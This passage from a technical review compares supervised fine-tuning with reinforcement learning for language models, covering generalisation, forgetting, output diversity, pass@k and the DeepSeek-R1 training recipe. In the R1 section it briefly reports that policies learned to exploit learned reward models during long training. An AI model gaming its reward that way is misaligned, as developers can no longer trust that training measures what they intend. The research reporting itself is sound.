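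Theory hasn't settled the question yet. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward model is linear and that the training data cover the relevant features, but the second assumption may not hold for unfamiliar requests.

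### Less varied answers

RLHF gave better answers than SFT, but they were also more alike. Kirk's team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety in three ways: how many different words and phrases the summaries used, how far apart they were in meaning, and how often their sentences contradicted or implied one another. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT's on the first two measures, and there was no meaningful difference on the third.

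RLHF's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than SFT's, which suggests mode collapse, where a model settles into a particular style regardless of the input. Rejection sampling with the same reward model did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. The team found no clear loss of variety in instruction following, but their measures were designed for short texts and RLHF's answers were long.

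When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the summaries became worse and even less varied, although in theory a heavier penalty should preserve more variety. The researchers don't explain this result. It is another sign that the formula for the RLHF optimum is a poor guide to what happens in a real training run.

The loss of variety may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a reward for novelty to PPO. Measured variety was 16.7% higher than with ordinary RLHF for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 6.2% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one, with a good balance between variety and quality.

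### When the rules of a game change

The best-known claim in this debate is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that can process images, some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation for each. The reward for PPO came from a program that checked answers, not from human preferences.

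In one task, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a jack, a queen and two 2s, for example, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 works under the training rule, but the new rule requires something like 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to follow "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

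| Change between training and test | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

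The card rows give the percentage of problems solved, and the rows for new directions give the percentage of correct steps. Every score rose with PPO and fell with further SFT. Under the new rules, SFT's drop is more striking than PPO's gain, which was only 3 or 3.5 points in the card game. An accuracy of 1.3% is worse than guessing, so the fine-tuned model probably kept writing compass directions that the new rule did not allow.

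Part of PPO's gain also depended on letting the model try again after the checker identified its errors, a feature that ordinary assistant training lacks. PPO improved the score under the new card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by 0.48 points with one round.

Chu and colleagues do not present PPO as a replacement for SFT. When they ran it directly on the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the software could not extract an answer from. Too much SFT was also a problem, because once a model had overfitted to the old rule, PPO could not restore its performance under the new one. They note that DeepSeek managed without SFT, but with a different base model.

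### Why the fine-tuned model ignored the rule

During SFT, the prompt always gave the same card values, so the model could reduce its loss without using the sentence that stated them. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the reported memorisation to such fixed prompts. When the training prompts varied, SFT models followed changed instructions. Demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning also helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

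This explains how SFT fails, but PPO also trained on a single rule, and its performance under the new one still improved. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better because it doesn't learn from every example. GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. SFT trains on all examples, including those far beyond the model's present ability.

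They tested this idea by sorting training images according to how many times out of eight a model labelled them correctly. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unfamiliar images were artistic versions of objects, such as drawings.

| SFT data | Familiar photographs | Artistic versions |
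|---|---|---|
| Easy (all eight correct) | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Hard (all eight wrong) | +7.1 | −14.1 |

Hard images did great damage, and even on familiar photographs they were no more useful than medium ones. The effects were much smaller in a second task, finding an object in a picture. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than GRPO. Their results resemble Gekhman's, where SFT on facts the model did not know made it worse at questions it could already answer. But Chu's team used PPO, which can still learn something when every answer fails, so this account may not explain their result.

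### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues used material closer to an assistant's work than a card game is. They trained models on mathematics and tested them in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning generalised more widely, while SFT often made models forget general abilities. They linked the difference to drift, since SFT had changed the models' outputs and internal activity more than reinforcement learning had.

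Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a similar comparison with two Qwen base models, using the same mathematical data for both methods. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods led to similar scores on the Math500 test, 69.2% for SFT and 71.4% for reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the base model scored 77.6%, compared with 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT.

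Some scores measure more than reasoning. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA after reinforcement learning. Each question has five options, so the base model did no better than chance, and much of the gain may have come from learning to give an answer in a usable form.

How well SFT generalises also depends on how long it runs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the pattern that Huan's team had reported. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Its mathematics improved a lot, but its other abilities improved little or got worse. When they continued for eight passes, many of the other scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

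| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, 1 pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, 8 passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, 8 passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

All three runs made 640 updates. The first two processed the same number of examples in total, so repeating a small set worked better than training once on a large one. Early in training, the model's answers became very long, and it had apparently learned to try one approach after another without making progress. The answers grew shorter as its scores recovered. Clear overfitting appeared only when the team doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

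The results also depended on the demonstrations. SFT on a dataset with poorer solutions reduced the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. SFT on long worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu's card game, raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. These solutions included checking work and abandoning bad attempts, which are useful habits in other subjects. Chu's team had trained without long reasoning of this kind.

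Weaker models gained less and sometimes copied only the length of the solutions. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues show that SFT can generalise widely under good conditions, but their experiments varied only SFT, so they cannot show whether it would match reinforcement learning.

### Giving SFT as much data

Most comparisons give both methods the same problems, but GRPO samples several answers to each problem, while SFT usually gets one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this difference could explain the gap between the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning.

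They then ran SFT on increasingly large datasets. Every dataset brought the model to roughly GRPO's level in mathematics, but the results on other subjects differed.

| SFT data | Number of answers | Other subjects, compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| One per problem that GRPO had solved at least once | About 10,000 | Worse, but better than the row above |
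| As many correct answers as GRPO had produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers as GRPO had produced, right or wrong | About 138,000 | As good or better |

The largest dataset included about 98,000 answers with wrong results, and SFT trained the model to imitate them. This helped, which is surprising because GRPO makes such answers less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these answers contain good intermediate steps. They also ran a test to rule out the extra computation as the cause of the improvement.

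The source of the answers also mattered. With one answer per problem, SFT on answers from the GRPO-trained model generalised better than SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. At full size, the best dataset took 90% of its answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on this mixture generalised better than GRPO itself. The experiment is good evidence that the SFT loss does not force a model to memorise, but much weaker evidence that developers could do without reinforcement learning, because most of the answers in the mixture came from a model trained with it.

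To find out what the additional answers contributed, the team used another model to label the solution methods in them and found 138 methods. Larger datasets contained more examples of rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often in other subjects. This is only a correlation, since the datasets also differed in size.

The team also proved, for a very simple network, that reinforcement learning spreads probability evenly over all the correct methods, while SFT fails on methods that are rare in its data. But the proof assumes that reinforcement learning can use the exact average reward, whereas a real model may never sample a rare method. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found the opposite in real models for mathematics, where token choices were more varied after SFT and more constrained after reinforcement learning.

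Answer format also affects these results. One of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro, is multiple choice with up to ten options. The base model scored 9.2% and the GRPO model 45.7%, while the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to produce a score that far below chance, so the model probably did not state its choice in the way the test required. That is still a failure to generalise, but it may be much easier to fix than a failure of reasoning.

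### Forgetting and distance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what models lose while learning something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings each for GRPO and SFT. GRPO rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. When they compared models that had learned the new task equally well, scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions had hardly changed after GRPO but had fallen after SFT. The better a model had learned the new task through SFT, the further its scores fell, and the loss was largest when that task was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference between the two methods.

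The team looked for the cause in a network small enough to train many times. It had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so it could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Forgetting meant getting worse at clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\,\big]$$

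where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training and $x$ ranges over inputs from the new task. It takes the average over the old model's answers, whereas the RLHF penalty takes it over the new model's. It is therefore large when training has made the old model's usual answers rare. This quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the team used. The RLHF version accounted for 93%, and measures of how much the network's parameters had changed for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the figure for the best predictor was 71%.

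Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. In the earlier example, the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a checker accepts only B and C, discarding A and rescaling the others gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. This policy has a KL divergence from the original of 0.92 in the RLHF direction, the smallest of any policy that always passes. Always answering C also passes every time, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest divergence. SFT trains the model to imitate its demonstrations, which might always answer C.

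If distance determines forgetting, SFT on answers close to the model's existing behaviour should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the team calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used them for SFT. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When a model was instead fine-tuned on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, it forgot about as much as the model that supplied the answers. Hou's results are consistent with this, because answers from the GRPO-trained model, which was closely related to the model being trained, were the better SFT data.

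### Fresh answers or negative examples?

Song Lai and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but according to Shenfeld's team they credited its negative examples, not its use of the model's own answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld's team trained models on the science questions in four ways:

| Training method | Uses the model's own answers | Pushes bad answers down | Forgetting |
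|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Low |
| SFT | No | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | No | Yes | High |

Only training on the model's own answers made a difference. This result comes from just one task, but the experiment was well controlled. Negative examples may still help a model learn the new task, as they did in some of Tajwar's experiments.

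The result probably does not extend to RLHF. In the InstructGPT experiments, PPO without the pretraining term lowered academic test scores more than SFT did, partly because PPO started from an SFT model and added its own changes to those SFT had already made. The type of reward probably matters too. A policy trained with a checker has nothing left to gain once every answer passes, but under a reward model some other answer can nearly always score higher, so the policy keeps changing until the KL penalty or the developers stop it.

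Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a model that moves further from its starting point while learning one task gets worse at others, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

### Looking inside the models

Shi's team examined what changes inside a model using a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time. After SFT on mathematics, the model had many features that were nearly absent from the base model, and it had lost some of the base model's own. The model trained with reinforcement learning had far fewer new features. The features most distinctive of SFT appeared early and stayed, while those most distinctive of reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training. This is consistent with the finding that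 SFT moves a model further from the base model.

The team then looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and searched for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across five tests. They found 50 in the Qwen3-4B model and 16 in the Qwen2.5-7B model. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 13% to 56%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge and reinforcement learning taught them to use it.

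The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the test used four-option multiple-choice questions that the base model had answered wrongly. Any disturbance that made the model choose at random would correct about a quarter of them. Several of the reported gains are not far above that level, and some are below it. The effects were in the same direction on two other tests that were not used to choose the features, which is better evidence.

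### Is it easier to judge than to write?

In most practical tests, including Lanchantin's, methods that use fresh answers from the policy do better than training the policy directly on people's comparisons, as DPO does. In theory, direct training should be at least as good. Reinforcement learning with a checker gets new information from every answer it checks, but RLHF learns nothing more about what people prefer once they have made their comparisons. A reward model can only lose some of the information in those comparisons, and sampling more answers from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences.

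To find the reason, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both routes, so that differences between algorithms could not affect the result. They found evidence that three popular explanations are wrong or incomplete: that training on fresh answers keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that it makes the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy. They also doubt that the usual argument about recovering from errors applies, because a language model cannot normally delete what it has written.

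The best-supported explanation was that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Most people can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it might take half an hour. If good summaries follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn that rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule. DPO has to learn how to write good summaries directly from the comparisons, which is harder to get right with the same data.

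This would also help explain Kirk's results, since a simple rule learned from one kind of request may still apply to another when a learned way of writing does not. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. If they are right, RLHF should have little advantage on tasks where an answer is as hard to judge as to write. Applying a rule widely also helps only if the rule is right. The rule that longer answers are better, for example, is very easy to learn from comparisons, and a policy can apply it to every request.

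## Does reinforcement learning create new capabilities?

People credit reinforcement learning with two kinds of new ability, which came from different rewards. The first appeared in InstructGPT, which could handle requests in French and about code after RLHF, though its human feedback hardly covered either. InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, whose pretraining data already included plenty of both, so RLHF probably added the tendency to follow instructions.

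The other kind, mostly credited to RLVR, includes long reasoning, programming and tool use. Most of the dispute is about these abilities, because a program can check the answers and count how often a model succeeds before and after training.

### o1 and R1-Zero

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advances of o1 and similar models in mathematics and programming mainly to large-scale RLVR. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

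In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning to a base model of 671 billion parameters without any supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human demonstrations would limit what the model could discover, partly because written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

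The training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers, but it did not score how the model reasoned. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the policy tended to exploit them in long runs.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and they increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the start of its working. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, since accuracy and length both jumped when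 the team doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 58.6% for its base model and 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base. Training on the checker's reward had improved the model's reasoning but made it worse at following instructions, which the reward did not measure.

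The experiment does not prove that reinforcement learning created the new habits. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

### The recipe for R1

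To turn this result into a usable assistant, DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of long worked solutions. The team sampled these from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with automatic rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. The language reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.
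3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by SFT on the selected answers together with other material such as writing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with a checker for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

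The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for the model at the end of each stage.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

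The two stages of reinforcement learning improved different things. Stage 2, which used automatic rewards, raised mathematics scores by 15 points but barely improved instruction following. Stage 4, which introduced the reward models, raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points and mathematics scores by less than 2. The helpfulness reward model was trained on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people, so this stage was closer to reinforcement learning from AI feedback than to RLHF. The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that the policy learned to exploit them during longer training.

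R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, so evidence about tool use comes from later models. R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at repairing real software, where slow tests had kept the team from using much reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's answers, which improved them more than reinforcement learning did. Yue and colleagues compared two models built on the same 7-billion-parameter base, one fine-tuned on R1's answers and the other trained with RLVR. Only the fine-tuned model solved more problems than the base model regardless of how many attempts each was allowed. These results suggest using reinforcement learning on a large model and then fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. They do not show that developers can do without reinforcement learning, because R1 learned its methods partly that way.

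### Three meanings of "new"

A model may have gained a "new" ability in at least three senses:

- It now does reliably what it used to do some of the time.
- It now finds in a few attempts a solution that used to take hundreds or thousands.
- It now solves a problem that it could not have solved in any number of attempts.

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

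$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% success rate fails 64 times in a row with probability $0.98^{64}$, or 27%, so its pass@64 is 73%. In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four answers is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

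With invented success rates, the three senses look like this:

| Sense of "new" | Success rate before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 40% → 80% | about 100% → about 100% |
| Fewer attempts needed | 0.1% → 5% | 6% → 96% |
| Previously unreachable | 0 → 1% | 0 → 47% |

Training that only makes a model more reliable raises pass@1 but does not change pass@64. Researchers call this sharpening, and use the term expansion when pass@k also rises at large $k$.

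Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 11% and its average pass@64 is 86%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@64 falls to 50%. Someone who can sample 64 answers and check them would therefore do better with the base model, even though the trained model is much better on a single attempt.

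### The case that it only sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on problems in mathematics, programming and the interpretation of diagrams. In nearly every test, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

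The gap also grew during training. In one of the researchers' own runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Part of the gap arose because the trained model's answers were less varied, but sampling from it more randomly to match the base model's variety did not close the gap.

In mathematics, a model can reach the correct answer by a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such school problems and 5 of 6 such competition problems. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

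They also argue that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as it assigned to its own more typical answers. This is suggestive, but they made the comparison on only two problems.

Verma ran a smaller version of the test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. With 30 test problems, that fall means 19 solved instead of 20, too small a difference to show that the model's range had narrowed. It is more informative that the ten problems the base model had failed in 64 attempts remained unsolved after training. The trained model's score on AIME problems that allowed long reasoning also dropped, from 45.8% to 22.2%, whereas runs that trained only a small add-on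 to the network kept their scores. Verma's result may therefore reflect one damaging way of updating a model more than it reflects reinforcement learning.

Verma also used 2,048 tokens of mathematical text to examine where training had changed the model's predictions. The half of the tokens about which the base model was least certain accounted for 99.8% of the change in probabilities. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning settles choices where the base model was uncertain and leaves its other predictions unchanged. That fits sharpening, but different choices at a few uncertain points can also lead to a solution the base model would almost never have reached.

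*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a base model could already solve the problems that training had apparently fixed. It identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, these were fairly easy cases. A problem counted as unsolved if the model's single most predictable answer was wrong, and with ordinary sampling the untrained model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time. Training made the model more reliable on them, but this result is weak evidence about harder problems.

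To separate reasoning from presentation, Du's team also scored a similar model's answers with and without requiring the correct format. Early training mostly taught the model to present its answer in a form the grader could read. Adding a few internal features to the untrained model had about the same effect. Over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. So some of what benchmarks record as better reasoning is better formatting, but longer training also improved reasoning.

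### The case that it expands

*ProRL* (2025), the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, claims that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The model was trained for much longer than usual on a broad range of tasks, and the reference model was periodically replaced with a newer version of the policy so that the policy could keep changing without a growing KL penalty. Verma, who cancelled a long run after seeing the pass@64 result, concedes that this method might have done better.

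The evidence from tasks with many steps is different. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, call tools, query databases and cross a simulated frozen lake, reacting to the results of each action. The trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts the researchers tried.

Most of what the trained model had learned was how to recover from mistakes. When both models chose an action in the same situation, the trained model's choice was better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those on the lake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also completed the programming task after an inserted mistake 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

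Recovering from mistakes has a large effect on success in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model makes a mistake at 20% of them. If any mistake is fatal, it succeeds $0.8^{20}$ of the time, or about 1%. If it recovers from half of its mistakes, it succeeds $0.9^{20}$ of the time, or about 12%. The base model may be able to make each recovery, but it very rarely makes all of them in a row. This also explains why the advantage depended on having enough turns. When Zhu's team allowed fewer actions, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

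Other researchers changed how training handles problems that the model never solves, which give GRPO no training signal under a pass-or-fail reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. They fine-tuned the model on 20 problems near the limit of its ability, using a stronger model's solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The procedure clearly extended what the models could solve, but the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because each round began with SFT on the stronger model's solutions.

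Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared partial credit with rewards for fully correct answers only. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to produce a particular film quotation, which it did about 0.5% of the time before training. Training raised this to 10% when only the exact words were rewarded, and to nearly 50% when the reward depended on how few edits would turn the answer into the quotation. In the other experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model practised a single competition problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the final answer counted, and to 92.2% when it got credit for each of five steps in the solution.

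Clay and colleagues present these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond a base model's pass@k. But a success rate of 0.5% gives a pass@64 of 27%, and a rate of 3.9% gives 92%. The base models could already reach both targets, and training greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. When the researchers first trained a model to avoid the target, its success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit, although it learned some of the steps towards the mathematical answer. The researchers also used the known solution to write the partial rewards, which developers cannot do for an unsolved problem.

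The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. Reinforcement learning on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When the researchers ran SFT first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT may be what narrows the model's range.

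The averages make these gains look more dependable than they were. On some of the earliest versions, some runs did not improve, and the reported results come from those that did. Reinforcement learning also helped less on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining increased the gain on those problems more than making the model four times larger. SFT on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each school problem gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning, so varied demonstrations can also widen the range of problems a model can solve.

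### Can both sides be right?

Differences in the starting point explain some of the disagreement. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) varied the starting point while keeping the task and the training the same. The task used two operations on a string of five digits. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 41872 into 18724 and then 48724. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations.

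Qu taught small models both operations separately, gave some of them examples of the operations combined, and then trained them all with a pass-or-fail reward. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Examples of combined operations | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
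| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

The model knew both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never earned a reward. After 100 examples it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 and pass@64 by 30 points or more. After 300 examples, most of the gain was in pass@1. The same training therefore appeared to fail, add new capabilities or sharpen existing ones, depending on how often the model already succeeded. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the mechanism should be general because a pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce successes that occur.

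How often a model succeeds before training depends on the type of task. A base model can often find the answer to a school mathematics problem by chance within 64 attempts, which leaves little room for pass@64 to rise. It is much less likely to complete a long series of actions, so the agents that Zhu's team trained had more room to improve. Partial credit helps when success is rare, because it lets training begin before the first complete success.

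Longer training does not explain the disagreement by itself. Pass@256 kept falling as Yue's team continued their run, while Du's model reasoned better after extra training. *ProRL* changed the length of training, the range of tasks and the treatment of the reference model together, so its success cannot be attributed to length alone. Yue's team did not test R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps with regular updates to its reference model, and their largest model was about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the largest training runs.

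SFT does not explain all the sharpening, although Bansal's results might suggest that it does. The models in Yue's mathematics tests went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their range still narrowed. The number of attempts could account for part of the difference between the two sets of results. Bansal's tests stopped at 32 attempts, whereas Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. Yue's base models were also much stronger, so they had more rare solutions to lose.

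Sharpening can also lead to expansion over several rounds. If a solution needs two unusual ideas, and a model has each of them one time in a thousand, it will combine them about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to find. If training first rewards one of the ideas on easier problems until it becomes routine, the combination appears about once in a thousand attempts, and training can start to reinforce it. Each round only makes existing behaviour more common, yet the model ends up solving problems that were out of reach in practice. Qu describes work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models already knew individual functions, and reinforcement learning taught them to combine these in ways they had not been shown and to apply this skill in new settings.

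Even if this account is correct, the losses at large $k$ are still real. A model can become better at combining ideas on some problems while losing unusual approaches to others, and a benchmark average does not separate the two effects.

### What many attempts can prove

If a base model produces a sound solution even once, later training did not create that solution from nothing. This is the strongest conclusion that large-$k$ sampling supports, and it depends on checking the reasoning, because a correct answer can be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

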